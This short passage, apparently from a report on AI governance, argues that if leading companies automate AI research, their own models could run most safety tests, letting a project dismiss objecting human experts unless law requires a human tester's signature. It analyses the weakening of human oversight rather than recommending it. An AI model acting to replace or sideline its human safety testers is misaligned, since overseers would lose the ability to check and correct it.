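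The experts' position would weaken further as AI took over their work. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If a project's own models could run most of its safety tests, the project could dismiss the experts who objected and keep testing, unless the law still required a human tester's signature.
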